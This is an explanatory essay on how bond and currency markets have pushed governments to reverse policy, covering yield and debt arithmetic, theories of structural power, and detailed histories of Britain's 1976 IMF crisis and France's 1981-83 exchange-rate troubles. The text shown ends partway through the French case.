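# When bond markets force governments to change course, and whether AI-run systems could do the same

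## How a bond price can constrain a government

Governments that spend more than they collect in taxes borrow the difference, mostly by selling bonds. A government bond is a tradable promise to pay fixed sums on fixed dates, usually a regular payment, called the coupon, and the amount borrowed at the end. Pension funds, banks, insurers and foreign central banks buy these bonds and resell them to one another, so a bond issued twenty years ago still has a price today.

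Several times in the past fifty years, after investors sold a government's bonds or currency, or depositors withdrew cash from the country's banks, the government publicly abandoned a measure it had announced. This happened in Britain in 1976 and 2022, France in 1983, Italy in 2011 and 2018, and Greece in 2015. The usual explanation is "bond vigilantes", a phrase from American finance in the 1980s for investors who sell, or refuse to buy, a government's bonds because they dislike its policy. This explanation fits some of the reversals better than others, since in several of them a central bank also had the means to relieve the pressure. AI raises the newer questions of whether automated trading would increase such pressure, and whether the measured performance of factories and public services run mostly by AI could put similar pressure on governments. The answers depend on how the pressure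 works, which is partly a matter of arithmetic and partly a matter of who depends on whom.

### Price and yield

Take a bond with thirty years to run that pays a coupon of 4 a year on a face value of 100. If investors can get 4% on comparable new bonds, they will pay 100 for it. Now suppose they come to want 5%, perhaps because they expect more inflation or have begun to doubt the government's plans. The contract fixes the coupon at 4, so only the price can adjust. Discounting each remaining payment at 5% a year gives the new price:

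$$P = \sum_{t=1}^{30} \frac{4}{1.05^{t}} + \frac{100}{1.05^{30}} \approx 61.5 + 23.1 = 84.6$$

Anyone who bought at 100 has lost about 15%, while a new buyer at 84.6 earns 5% a year until the bond matures, partly from the coupons and partly because the state will still pay back 100 at the end. That yearly return at the current price is the yield, and it rises when the price falls because the same payments now cost less to buy. Traders measure changes in yield in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so this bond's yield has risen by 100 basis points. In the euro area they also watch the spread, the gap between one country's yield and that of a safer benchmark, usually Germany's.

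The same rise in yields takes about 8% off the price of a ten-year bond with a 4% coupon but less than 2% off a two-year one, because the holder of the ten-year bond receives below-market coupons for longer.

### What a higher yield costs the budget

A fall in bond prices does not change what the treasury owes on its old debt. An investor who sells a bond is paid by the buyer, not the state, and the buyer takes over the claim at a lower price. The state pays more when it next borrows, and most states borrow all the time because they repay maturing bonds by issuing new ones.

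Economists track the result with a short formula for the yearly change in the debt ratio:

$$\Delta d = (r - g)\,d - p$$

Here *d* is public debt as a share of GDP (yearly economic output), *r* is the average interest rate on that debt, *g* is the growth rate of GDP in money terms, and *p* is the primary surplus, which is revenue minus all spending except interest, as a share of GDP. Each year, interest raises the debt ratio by *rd*, growth lowers it by roughly *gd*, and a primary surplus lowers it by *p*. If debt is 100% of GDP and both *r* and *g* are 4%, a government that balances its budget before interest keeps the ratio steady. If *r* rises to 5%, the ratio grows by one percentage point a year unless the government raises taxes or cuts spending by a total of 1% of GDP.

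But *r* is an average over all outstanding debt, so it moves slowly. Suppose the same state refinances a tenth of its debt each year, and yields rise by one percentage point and stay there. In the first year it pays the extra point on bonds worth 10% of GDP, which costs 0.1% of GDP. The cost rises to 0.2% in the second year and reaches the full 1% only in the tenth, once every old bond has matured. A deficit speeds this up a little, because a state that borrows a further 4% of GDP in the first year pays the new rate on 14% of GDP instead of 10%.

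For a government that spends 40% of GDP, that first-year bill is 0.25% of its budget. Forecasters also count the interest due in later years, and a government with a rule about future debt may have to act on their projections now. Even so, the interest bill alone doesn't adequately explain why a government would retreat within days.

### Effects that arrive sooner

A bond sell-off can move the exchange rate within minutes, because foreign holders who sell a country's bonds often sell its currency too. A weaker currency makes imported fuel and food more expensive. If the government has promised a fixed exchange rate, its central bank has to defend it by spending its limited foreign reserves or raising interest rates.

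Mortgage rates rise next, because lenders set rates on new fixed-rate loans according to government yields, or market rates that move closely with them. A household that has to renew a loan of 200,000 after rates rise by one percentage point pays about 2,000 a year more in interest.

Banks hold government bonds as their safe asset. A bank with a tenth of its assets in thirty-year bonds like the one above would lose 1.5% of its assets, or a quarter of its capital if that capital is 6% of assets. Accounting rules often let a bank ignore the loss if it keeps the bonds to maturity, but that stops helping if depositors want their money back. Higher yields reduce the present value of the pensions that pension funds owe, so many funds should end up better off. But a fund that has borrowed against its bonds must hand over cash as prices fall, and it may have to sell bonds to raise that cash, as British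 funds did in 2022.

These effects also feed back into the debt formula. In the example, a one-point rise in yields takes ten years to add a full point to *r*, while a one-point fall in growth adds 1% of GDP to the debt ratio in the first year.

The state still has to find buyers for bonds worth 10% of GDP every year. If all buyers stay away, the shortfall is 10% of GDP rather than 0.1%, and fear of that outcome can help cause it. A lender of last resort, which is a central bank able and willing to lend or buy bonds when private buyers withdraw, can cover the shortfall, though this may raise inflation. States with monetary sovereignty, which borrow in a currency that their own central bank issues and lets float, can usually count on such a lender. Members of the euro area share a central bank that answers to no single government.

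### A limit that nobody has to impose

A government may retreat even if nobody involved wants it to change policy. The fund manager who sells wants to avoid a loss, and the mortgage lender wants to cover its costs. This kind of limit is called a structural constraint. It arises because the state depends on decisions that others make in their own interest, and it doesn't require anyone to lobby or threaten. Political scientists and sociologists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, thinking more about private investment than public debt.

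Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, gave the best-known image of how markets constrain governments in "The Market as Prison" (1982). He argued that governments in a market economy have to induce people to invest and hire because they cannot order them to. A reform that makes investment less rewarding therefore causes unemployment or slow growth, even if nobody intends it. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates this with the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. Some voters would like it, but no party proposes it because firms would cut jobs and capital would leave.

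The sociologist Fred Block had worked out the mechanism in more detail in a 1977 essay, now available with a 2020 epilogue as Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. He disagreed with fellow Marxists who explained policy by asking which capitalists had captured the state. He argued that officials need a healthy economy whatever their own politics, because tax revenue and borrowing depend on it and voters turn on a government that presides over a slump. Private investors largely determine how healthy the economy is, so their decisions can block a policy even when none of them intends to. Those decisions depend on "business confidence", his term for the sum of firms' separate judgements about the political and economic climate. He thought those judgements were crude and short-sighted, since confidence falls in times of turmoil and recovers when order returns, even if that order is brutal.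 He considered lobbying and campaign money secondary influences, "the icing on the cake".

Block then describes a left-of-centre government that wins an election and attempts major reforms, a composite that draws on Chile under Salvador Allende. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. The government can calm them by promising orthodox policy. If it continues its reforms instead, inflation and capital flight produce a currency crisis, and it responds with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. The controls frighten domestic firms, which stop investing, and the resulting unemployment destroys the government's support. Block accepts that people sometimes conspire against such governments, but argues that the crisis can happen without a conspiracy. Because he built the story from cases that ended badly, it is evidence that this sequence can occur, but little evidence of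 how often it does.

Block also says the veto fails during major wars, deep depressions and postwar reconstruction. The epilogue gives the example of Franklin Roosevelt, who took the United States off the gold standard in 1933. Investors would normally have moved their capital abroad, but Block says they kept it in the country because they saw no safer place to send it. So the constraint depends on investors' alternatives as well as on the policy.

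### Lobbying, threats and ambiguous warnings

One way to tell a structural constraint from other kinds of pressure is to check whether the government has anyone to negotiate with. A lobbyist wants something specific and can accept a compromise. A creditor who refuses to lend unless the government cuts its deficit can drop that condition. But when ten thousand investors each decide to hold fewer of a country's bonds, they have made no demand, and no one can reverse that decision on behalf of the others.

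Investors may withdraw money to press for a change of policy or for ordinary commercial reasons. YES! Magazine's *The Secret to Corporate Power* reserves the term "capital strike" for cases in which owners withhold investment and promise to bring it back in return for a change of policy. A carmaker that cuts production because demand has dropped is not on strike. Real cases can be harder to classify. Before a Swedish election, the industrialist Jacob Wallenberg told the *Financial Times* there was a risk that entrepreneurs would leave the country. Good Authority, a political science site, treats the remark as a fine illustration of Lindblom's structural power. It is at least as good an illustration of lobbying, because Lindblom's mechanism works without public warnings, and a prominent investor who predicts an exodus during a campaign is also trying to influence the result.

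### How automatic the constraint is

Business often loses political battles even though states depend heavily on investors. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, notes that older scholarship struggled to explain why. Hacker and Pierson (2002) offer the most useful answer in *Business Power and Social Policy*, a study of the early American welfare state. They accept that the pressure arises "automatically and apolitically", from separate decisions in thousands of firms, but argue that its strength varies. It is stronger when capital can move elsewhere more easily, and it applies only to policies that threaten profits.

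Both points apply to bonds, with some changes. Bondholders are among the most mobile investors, because they can sell within hours, while a factory owner needs years to move a plant. But bondholders want something narrower than employers do. They want to be paid in full, in money that has kept its value, and many policies that employers hate don't affect that.

Hacker and Pierson add that the prospect of lost investment can put a problem on a government's agenda and rule out some answers, but it does not determine which remaining answer the government chooses. A jump in yields could lead to a tax rise, a spending cut, a new finance minister or bond purchases by the central bank. They would look to lobbying and other direct influence to explain the choice. The threat of lost investment can therefore cause a reversal while lobbying shapes the new policy, and evidence for one is not evidence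 against the other.

Scholars disagree more about whether officials' beliefs matter. Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor, who study bank regulation, argue that the threat of disinvestment influences a government only if its members find the threat credible. *Structural Power without the Structure* (Kalaitzake 2022) responds that this is true only in some situations, and classifies situations by whether capital actually leaves and whether officials believe it will.

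| | Officials fear flight and make concessions | Officials discount the danger and go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Capital leaves | Concessions fail: Greece, late 2009 to early 2012 | The government has to retreat: France under François Mitterrand |
| Capital stays | Concessions were unnecessary: Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, 2009–10 | The reform survives: British rules on bank capital |

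The Greek case is the strongest evidence that beliefs can be irrelevant. Even after the government accepted austerity, yields on its ten-year bonds stayed between 10% and 35% for two years, because investors wanted the cuts but also expected them to deepen the debt. Kalaitzake compares this to a natural disaster. The comparison seems right for the Greek government, which had run out of tools, but wrong for the euro area, because its central bank still had some.

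Kalaitzake also separates the choice among feasible policies from the limits that determine which policies count as feasible. These limits make reversals hard to study, because a government that anticipates investors' reaction never announces the measure and so has nothing to reverse. The visible cases therefore over-represent governments that misjudged investors or decided to test them.

### Taxing capital without losing it

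The strongest theoretical objection comes from a 1988 formal model of the state's dependence on capital by the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein. They found that, with the right taxes and transfers, private investment can continue under almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners of capital.

A tax on profits that owners withdraw and spend shows how this can happen. If the rate is 40%, an owner who withdraws 100 in profit today has 60 to spend. An owner who reinvests the 100 for a year at 10% has 110, or 66 after tax. The return on waiting is still 10%, as it would be without the tax, so the owner has no reason to invest less. But if the government announces the tax a year ahead, the owner can withdraw 100 tax-free today or wait and receive 66, and will withdraw the money today. The other half of their result is that policies that do no harm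 to investment once in force can reduce it while people are expecting them.

Their model concerns productive investment, so applying it to bonds requires some inference. The reassuring half of its findings suggests that a state can redistribute a great deal and still borrow cheaply if its taxes cover its spending, because the debt formula includes the primary surplus but not who pays for it. The other half looks worse for governments. Bond prices move on expectations, and investors can mark down thirty years of payments on the afternoon of a budget speech. The heaviest selling may then come between announcement and implementation, when a government can still easily withdraw the measure. Governments may therefore abandon some policies that would have been harmless once in force.

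### Four questions for each case

The same questions apply to every episode, from Britain in 1976 onwards.

1. What had the government announced? Without a public commitment, a later change of policy may be no reversal at all.
2. Which signal moved? It may have been a yield, a spread, the exchange rate or the level of bank deposits, and its timing matters, because a signal that moved only after the retreat cannot have caused it.
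3. Who could have relieved the pressure? If a central bank or an official lender could have done so and set terms, the government was facing a creditor's threat as well as a structural constraint.
4. What did the government reverse? Dropping one tax cut is a much smaller thing than giving up a whole programme, and ministers may have wanted the change already and used market pressure as cover for it.

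## Britain in 1976: the sterling crisis and the IMF loan

By December 1976, Britain's Labour government had agreed to cut public spending in return for a $3.9 billion loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. Labour had been elected in 1974 on a promise to shift wealth and power towards working people. Britain's monetary sovereignty should have made it hard for investors to force anything on the government, but the country was short of dollars, and the Bank of England could create only pounds. The Bank's own trading had helped to start the shortage.

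### A fall that the Treasury wanted

At the start of 1976 a pound bought about $2.02, and officials at the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, thought this made exports too expensive. Rogers (2009), in *The Politics of Economic Policy Making in Britain*, quotes minutes from February in which the officials said they needed a depreciation of about 20%, which implied a rate near $1.60. They thought only half that fall was feasible within the year.

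On 4 March the Bank bought $232 million with pounds, about fifteen times its average purchase over the previous six months. The next day it cut its minimum lending rate, the rate at which it lent to the money market, and the pound fell below $2. Currency dealers suspected that the authorities wanted a cheaper pound, and they sold sterling. Within two weeks the Bank had spent $1.35 billion, a fifth of its reserves, to slow the fall.

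Many historians have treated the purchase as an accident. Kathleen Burk and Alec Cairncross, who wrote *Goodbye, Great Britain* (1992) without access to the archives, thought neither the Treasury nor the Bank had knowingly started the slide. Several later accounts blamed sales of pounds by Nigeria's central bank. Naef (2022), in *The 1976 IMF Crisis*, found no Nigerian sale in the Bank dealers' reports for that day and argues that the purchase was deliberate. Its size alone would not prove this, because the Bank also bought dollars to rebuild its reserves, but Naef also cites notes of a meeting at which Denis Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), said that "the essence of a slide" was to hide the authorities' role. The government therefore probably made the first move itself, rather than investors reacting to its budget.

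The Bank then had to raise its lending rate twice, to 11½% by late May. In June the central banks of the other Group of Ten rich countries offered Britain a six-month credit of $5.3 billion. Healey told the cabinet that this had only given them more time, and that without renewed confidence Britain would have to borrow from the IMF to repay it. On 22 July he announced £1 billion of spending cuts for the financial year 1977–78 and a rise of two percentage points in employers' national insurance contributions. According to *Public expenditure*, the Hansard record of his statement, he wanted to reduce that year's public sector borrowing requirement from about £10½ billion to £9 billion. The borrowing requirement was the main British measure of the deficit and included borrowing by local authorities and state industries.

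### The autumn run on the pound

The pound stayed near $1.77 in August. In early September, dealers grew nervous about a threatened seamen's strike and a proposal by Labour's National Executive Committee to nationalise some large banks and insurers. James Callaghan, who had become prime minister in April, did not want to keep spending heavily to support the pound, and the Bank of England stopped buying pounds on 9 September. It raised its lending rate to 13% the next day, but that helped only briefly.

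On 3 September, when the market was still calm, a Treasury paper argued for applying for the IMF loan, and on 23 September a committee of ministers agreed to open negotiations. On 28 September the pound fell to $1.63, and Healey, on his way to the IMF's annual meeting, turned back at Heathrow airport. The next day he announced that Britain would apply. Pickford (2016), in *Britain's big bailout, December 15, 1976*, calls the airport scene the crisis's "most potent symbol", but it gives a misleading picture of how the government decided, because ministers had agreed to negotiate five days earlier.

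The Bank of England raised its lending rate to 15% on 7 October. On 25 October the pound lost as much as five cents after a newspaper reported that the IMF considered $1.50 the right rate. Three days later the pound reached its low of about $1.55, amid reports of political opposition to further spending cuts.

### What each kind of pressure did

The falling pound raised import prices while Healey was trying to bring down inflation through a pay agreement with the unions. It also frightened officials. Simon Wren-Lewis, then a young Treasury economist, recalls on his blog Mainly Macro (2017) that his seniors seemed to believe in a "cliff", meaning that if the exchange rate moved far enough from its target, it would collapse with no lower limit. He reads the crisis as a failed attempt to hold the pound above its market level. On that reading, the government needed so many dollars partly because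 it would not let the pound fall to that level. Letting it fall would have saved reserves but probably raised inflation further, and nobody knew where the pound would settle.

The reserves limited how long the Bank could support the pound. Between 4 March and 1 November it spent a net $5.5 billion on the foreign exchange market, by Naef's count. When ministers approved talks with the IMF, they had been warned in a paper that the remaining reserves would pay for less than two months' imports.

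Britain had drawn about $1.5 billion of the June credit and had to repay it in December. It had enough dollars to do so before the first IMF instalment, of $1.1 billion, arrived in January, but the repayment left less for defending the pound. Because it had to repay the credit, Britain also had to deal with a creditor who could set terms, since Treasury officials expected anyone who lent Britain large sums to insist on policy changes.

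The gilt market put pressure on the government's sterling finances. When pension funds and other investors outside the banking system bought gilts, they paid with existing deposits. When they didn't buy, the government had to borrow more from the banks, and this borrowing created new money. Davenport (1976) reported in *The crisis revealed* that the main measure of the money supply had grown at an annual rate of 26.9% in the three months to mid-September. Healey had said in July that growth should be about 12% for the year. Davenport blamed the jump partly on the Treasury's failure to sell gilts to the public.

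Investors had a reason to delay buying gilts even if they wanted nothing from the government, though commentators called this a buyers' strike. A Treasury minister explained in Hansard (1976) that expectations about future rates matter more than their present level. Suppose an investor buys an eighteen-year gilt at its face value of 100, with a coupon of 14½%. If yields rise by one percentage point soon afterwards, its price falls to about 94. Waiting a month costs the investor at most 1.2 in lost interest, so waiting is worthwhile if such a rise seems reasonably likely. A small increase in interest rates can then make investors less willing to buy, because they take it as a sign of more to come.

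The strike was also not continuous. GlobalCapital's *Goodbye Great Britain* (2016) dates it from May, but the Bank of England's *Financial review* (1976) says the authorities sold more gilts in the second quarter than in the first. In late September investors applied for more of a new 14½% gilt than the Bank was offering. Demand dried up again within days, when the falling pound made another interest rate rise look likely.

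The rise to 15% ended the strike, apparently because investors thought rates had peaked. The Bank announced two new gilt issues the next day and had sold all of the long-dated one by 4 November. It sold a record £3,180 million of gilts net in the last three months of the year, against £590 million in the previous three. The gilt market therefore helped to force the rise in interest rates, but investors were already buying again when the cabinet debated the IMF's terms. They were buying partly because they hoped for spending cuts. The Bank of England's *Financial review* (1977) attributes November's rise in gilt prices to confidence in sterling and to expected action on borrowing. If the cabinet had rejected the terms, investors might have stopped buying again.

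### The cabinet argument

The IMF team arrived in London on 1 November. By then the Treasury had raised its forecast of borrowing in 1977–78 to about £11 billion, and the IMF wanted it down to around £8½ billion. Ministers had told Treasury officials not to discuss policy changes, so the talks seemed stuck. Then on 19 November Sir Douglas Wass, the Treasury's most senior official, privately accepted that the kind of two-year programme the IMF had in mind was reasonable in principle, but the cabinet was harder to persuade.

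Healey told colleagues that he had judged cuts necessary "independently of the Fund", and that without the loan Britain could not finance its external deficit. Anthony Crosland, the foreign secretary, replied that no reasonable argument supported cuts on this scale. Ministers who opposed the July package had already pointed out that the economy was unlikely to be short of labour or capacity in 1977, so the government did not need to cut its own demand to make room for exports. Crosland also thought Britain had more bargaining power than Healey allowed. He wrote that the IMF could not risk refusing the loan if Britain threatened to restrict imports.

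Tony Benn, the energy secretary, wanted to restrict imports in earnest. His Alternative Economic Strategy included quotas on imported manufactures, tighter exchange controls and a committee to direct investment to priority industries. He believed the IMF might still lend, because other countries had too much at stake in the British economy. Peter Shore, another left-wing minister, added that other countries would have no legal case for retaliation.

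The cabinet discussed these papers on 1 December. The government's policy advisers had warned that Britain could not put up all the barriers fast enough to stop sterling collapsing, and that European Community law forbade them. This warning was a serious objection to Benn's plan, because importers and foreign holders of pounds would have tried to get their money out before the controls took effect. It was a weaker objection to Crosland's plan, because he mainly wanted to use the threat of barriers to bargain with the IMF, but he still needed the IMF to concede before sterling collapsed.

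On 2 December Callaghan recorded that a majority had accepted an adjustment of £1½ billion in 1977–78 "in order to get the loan". The IMF's managing director, Johannes Witteveen, asked for £3 billion in the second year, and Healey told him to "take a running jump". They settled on a smaller adjustment, with more to follow if the economy grew quickly. Wass then gave Callaghan a plan in case the talks failed. It included spending cuts of up to £1 billion, higher duties on tobacco, alcohol and oil, and an import deposit scheme that would shrink the economy sharply. Under this plan, ministers who rejected the IMF's terms would have faced a harsher package, although the plan came from a department that favoured the loan.

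### The terms and what followed

Healey announced the agreement on 15 December, promising to cut borrowing from a forecast £10½ billion to £8.7 billion in 1977–78, and from £11½ billion to £8.6 billion in 1978–79 (Hansard, 1976). Spending cuts of £1 billion in the first year and £1½ billion in the second made up most of the measures. The IMF also capped domestic credit expansion (roughly, the growth of credit to the government and the private sector) at £9 billion in 1976–77 and £7.7 billion in 1977–78, according to The Spectator's *In the City*. If investors stopped buying gilts again, the government could no longer borrow from the banks instead without risking a breach of the cap.

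Confidence returned quickly. The pound ended January 1977 at about $1.71, above the $1.60 or so that Treasury officials had wanted a year earlier. By early February the Bank had lowered its lending rate to 12%.

The borrowing forecasts were far too high. In July Healey had expected borrowing of about £11½ billion in 1976–77, and in December he told Parliament that the forecasts for later years rested on overly favourable assumptions. Economics Help's *UK – IMF Crisis of 1976* gives the actual figure for 1976–77 as £8.5 billion and adds that Britain never drew the full loan. So borrowing was below the following year's limit before the main cuts took effect. This supports Crosland's view that the cuts were larger than necessary, but the markets were reacting to forecasts. On 8 November the pound was about three cents lower than three days earlier, after reports that the official figures had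 underestimated borrowing.

### Did markets end Keynesian policy?

For three decades after the Second World War, British governments used tax cuts and public spending to keep unemployment low, an approach called Keynesian after the economist John Maynard Keynes. In the usual account, financial markets and the IMF ended this approach in the autumn of 1976. Bogdanor (2016) says in *The IMF Crisis, 1976* that the cabinet's decision ended plans to expand the economy and improve social services.

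The dates don't fit that account well. In an article on four "myths" of the crisis (1992), Steve Ludlam pointed out that Healey had already made substantial cuts in April 1975 and February 1976. Cash limits, which fixed in advance how much a department could spend even if prices rose, already covered three-quarters of the spending that Parliament voted each year. The government had set its money-supply figure in July and had in effect given up full employment as its main aim even earlier. Ludlam concluded that the IMF deal "merely codified a change of political course already well underway".

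Callaghan's speech to the Labour conference at the end of September also came before the loan. He told delegates that the government could no longer spend its way out of a recession, and that doing so had only ever worked by adding to inflation. But he spoke in the week the government applied for the loan, and OFCE's *Politics and public deficits* (2025) argues that he used the IMF's authority to change positions within his government. The speech is therefore weaker evidence of an independent change of mind than cuts made a year earlier.

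Some Keynesian reasoning also survived the loan. In July Healey had defended large deficits in a recession and argued for reducing them as the economy recovered, which is ordinary demand management. The December agreement required a further squeeze only if growth exceeded 3½% a year. But the government had become unwilling to expand demand while inflation was high and lenders were nervous, even though Healey called the level of unemployment unacceptable.

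Rogers goes further than Ludlam and argues that the Treasury used the crisis as cover for cuts it already wanted. In December 1974 Wass had recommended higher taxes and lower spending, while noting that Healey might find this politically impossible without an "external crisis which would justify it". In October 1976 Healey agreed to hold back further cuts until after the IMF talks, partly because announcing them sooner would have been politically difficult. The size of the cuts also fits Rogers's argument, since the July and December packages together took £2 billion off planned spending for 1977–78, about what the Treasury's overseas finance officials had wanted in June.

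Rogers's evidence still leaves a role for markets. Wass warned in his 1974 paper that the deficit would become unsustainable "on confidence grounds", so the Treasury's preference for cuts already reflected what it expected lenders to do. The evidence also does not show that officials planned the crisis. In his history *Decline to Fall* (2008), Wass says that the documents contain no contingency plan for the events of 1976. The Treasury and the cabinet also wanted different things. In a 1997 study, Mark Harmon took Labour's programme as the guide to what the government wanted and concluded that outside coercion produced the retreat from it. He and Rogers disagree partly because they describe the preferences of different people.

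The cabinet minutes are the best evidence of what the crisis caused. On 23 November Callaghan concluded that many ministers found the proposed cuts too large, and nine days later a majority accepted £1½ billion of adjustment to get the loan. Without the crisis they would probably not have agreed to a second package that year, or to credit ceilings set with the IMF. The run on the pound and the gilt strike also explain most of the rise in the lending rate from 9% in April to 15% in October. The wider turn towards tighter spending control, money-supply targets and a lower priority for full employment had begun before March, and the crisis only hastened it. Without the crisis, officials would have kept pressing for these changes but might have waited much longer for a cabinet willing to agree.

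## France from 1981 to 1983: staying in the European Monetary System

In 1976 the British government could let the pound fall if it accepted more inflation. When François Mitterrand won the French presidency in May 1981, bringing the left to power after 23 years in opposition, his government had less freedom because France had promised its European partners to keep the franc within narrow limits. The new government raised the minimum wage and social benefits, gave workers a fifth week of paid holiday and nationalised large banks and industrial firms. By the end of March 1983 it had devalued the franc three times and announced two austerity plans. The pressure fell mainly on the exchange rate and much less on government bonds. France could therefore have escaped some of it by leaving the exchange-rate system, and Mitterrand seriously considered doing so.

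### Bands, interventions and realignments

The European Monetary System (EMS), which began in 1979, gave each currency in its exchange-rate mechanism a central rate against the others. Market rates could move up to 2.25% on either side of it, or 6% for the Italian lira. If the central rate was 3 francs to the German mark, for example, the franc could weaken to about 3.07. At that limit both central banks had to buy francs, the Banque de France with marks from its reserves and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, with marks of its own.

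*Better Than the Euro?* (Höpner and Spielau, 2017) explains that this duty had no limit in theory. But it weighed more heavily on the country with the weaker currency, because the Bundesbank could create marks while the Banque de France had to spend reserves or borrow. Before the system started, the Bundesbank had also obtained the German chancellor's agreement that it could stop supporting weak currencies if the support threatened price stability in Germany.

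Governments could change a central rate that had become untenable, but every member had to agree to the change, called a "realignment". A country that wanted to devalue therefore had to negotiate with its partners, who could ask for changes in its domestic policy.

France was likely to need realignments because its inflation, 13.4% in 1981, stayed more than six percentage points above Germany's. At a fixed exchange rate, French goods would become about 6% more expensive each year relative to German ones, and within nine months the difference would equal the full width of the band. Two of Mitterrand's ministers, Jean-Pierre Chevènement and Michel Rocard, urged him to devalue heavily as soon as he took office. He refused, so currency dealers could be fairly sure that the franc still had to fall against the mark and had to guess only the timing.

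### Expanding alone

The stimulus gave French households more to spend while some of France's main customers were cutting back. In 1982 the French economy grew by 2.5%, while West Germany's shrank by 0.4% (Fulla 2023, *The Neoliberal Turn that Never Was*). French demand for imports rose faster than foreign demand for French exports, and the trade deficit grew from 0.8% of GDP in 1981 to 2.1% in 1982.

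A trade deficit drains reserves only if foreign lenders don't want the francs that importers sell to pay foreign suppliers. The central bank then has to buy those francs itself to keep the exchange rate within the band. *France’s 1983 “turn toward austerity” as a regulatory process* (Eloire, 2020) describes the fear among the president's advisers that currency dealers, who watched the trade balance closely, might sell francs in response to a large deficit. The Banque de France would then have to spend reserves, and if these ran low it could no longer keep the franc in the EMS. Dealers who expected this would have a reason to sell even more.

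French officials had expected a milder problem. On the day Mitterrand took office, the finance ministry's forecasters wrote that a stimulus of about 0.75% of national output would help growth without worsening the trade balance too much. Many forecasters also expected the world economy to recover in 1982, which would have raised French exports.

The actual stimulus was somewhat larger than that. Fulla puts the cost of the 1981 measures at 1% of GDP. Eloire's figure of 1.7% comes from research that counted the measures of 1981 and 1982 together, so it probably includes a second year of spending. On either estimate, the stimulus was smaller than the conservative government's in 1975, which cost 2% of GDP according to Fulla and 2.3% according to Eloire. But Eloire and Dallery (2023) point out in *Analyser la politique économique à partir de facteurs sociaux* that much of the 1975 money was a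 one-off, whereas more of the socialists' spending was permanent and hard to withdraw.

With hindsight, Eloire doubts that the trade deficit justified the advisers' alarm. It had grown much less in volume than in money terms, partly because the devaluations had made imports more expensive, and trade was nearly back in balance in 1983. That recovery is weak evidence for Eloire's view, however, because it came after the government had restrained demand for imports, and the deficit might not have closed without austerity.

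### Three devaluations and two austerity plans

Each time the franc was devalued, the mark rose, so the franc fell further against the mark than the headline devaluation. The first two columns below show how each currency's central rate changed against the system's common unit of account.

| | Franc | Mark | Franc's fall against the mark | Domestic measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1981 | −3% | +5.5% | 8.1% | Freeze on 15 billion francs of spending |
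| June 1982 | −5.75% | +4.25% | 9.6% | First austerity plan |
| March 1983 | −2.5% | +5.5% | 7.6% | Second austerity plan |

Over eighteen months the franc lost 23% of its official value in marks.

Jacques Delors, the finance minister, obtained the spending freeze of October 1981 and called publicly for a "pause" in reforms a month later, which infuriated Mitterrand and the prime minister, Pierre Mauroy. By June 1982 Mauroy had come to agree with Delors, and his advisers drafted most of the first austerity plan. It froze prices and all wages except the minimum wage until the end of October, limited the 1983 budget deficit to 3% of GDP and aimed to bring inflation down to 10%.

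Delors announced the second plan on 25 March 1983. It included a compulsory loan from taxpayers, a 1% surcharge on taxable income, higher taxes on alcohol and tobacco, and a limit on the currency that tourists could take abroad. Some accounts give its size as 65 billion francs and others as 20 billion. Delors meant to reduce domestic demand by the larger amount. Védrine (1996), the president's diplomatic adviser, puts this reduction at 2% of national output in his memoir, *Les mondes de François Mitterrand*, and says it was to come from household consumption and state spending. Eloire gives 20 billion for the reduction in demand and the public deficit, but lists the tax rises and the compulsory loan separately. The smaller figure therefore seems to cover only the budget savings, and the larger one the whole plan.

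### A run that few people could see

By early 1983 the Banque de France was supporting the franc partly with borrowed money. Its governor, Renaud de la Genière, explained this on 8 March to the Comité des gouverneurs (1983), the committee of European Community central-bank governors, whose minutes were confidential. France had local elections that month and West Germany had just held a general election, and dealers expected a realignment once voting was over. The bank had therefore held the franc well above its floor to discourage an early rush to sell. In February it sold so much foreign currency that the franc stayed in the upper part of the EMS band and looked fairly strong to anyone watching only the exchange rate.

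In the first week of March the bank spent almost as much as in the whole of February. The left did badly in the first round of the local elections on Sunday 6 March. The next day the bank stopped supporting the franc above the level at which intervention was compulsory, and the franc fell to its floor against the mark. At the same time, short-term interest rates on francs lent outside France rose sharply, which made it more expensive to bet against the franc, so speculation paused.

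Selling borrowed francs for marks could still be worthwhile. Those rates had been around 20% a year since August 1982, so borrowing francs for a month cost about 1.7%. The March realignment raised the official price of a mark by 8.2% in francs. If the market rate had moved by the same amount, a speculator could have gained several times the interest.

Exchange controls kept much of this pressure out of the domestic economy. French banks, firms and households could not freely move money into foreign currency, or into francs held abroad, to earn the higher rate, so comparable interest rates inside France were only 13% to 15%. De la Genière told the other governors that he had not raised them because even an extra three or four points would not have been enough. The run on the franc therefore drained reserves but did little to raise the cost of borrowing at home.

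Bond investors put some pressure on the government. Eloire and Dallery attribute the peak in French long-term interest rates around the 1981 election to investors' fear of a socialist victory, although rates had been climbing since 1979. The state later had to refinance its debt at higher rates and for shorter periods. But American monetary policy had raised borrowing costs across Western Europe, and French public debt was low by international standards. Fulla regards the state's financial trouble as a temporary shortage of cash.

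The public knew little about the reserves, which advisers discussed in confidential memos, or about the argument over leaving the EMS. The journalist Serge July revealed that argument in the newspaper Libération on 14 March, a week before the decision. According to Eloire, the sources who leaked it to July included people on both sides.

### Leave or stay

Mitterrand had asked an informal group, soon nicknamed the "evening visitors", to work out an alternative to austerity. It included Jean Riboud, who ran the oil-services company Schlumberger, and several ministers, among them Chevènement and the budget minister, Laurent Fabius. They proposed floating the franc and lowering charges on businesses to encourage investment. But the group disagreed about its aims. Riboud mainly wanted to help French firms, which was not what the Socialists had promised in 1981. Chevènement later admitted that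 the group had never worked out its policy in enough detail.

The advisers who wanted to stay in the EMS argued that leaving would bring harsher austerity. On 21 February Élisabeth Guigou, one of Mitterrand's economic advisers, told him that France had borrowed 90 billion francs in 1982 and could not borrow more abroad without accepting conditions. If the franc left, she wrote, France would need a loan from the European Community or the IMF before the end of the year, and the lender would impose a recovery plan. Jean-Louis Bianco, the president's chief of staff, also warned that leaving the EMS "would put us in the IMF".

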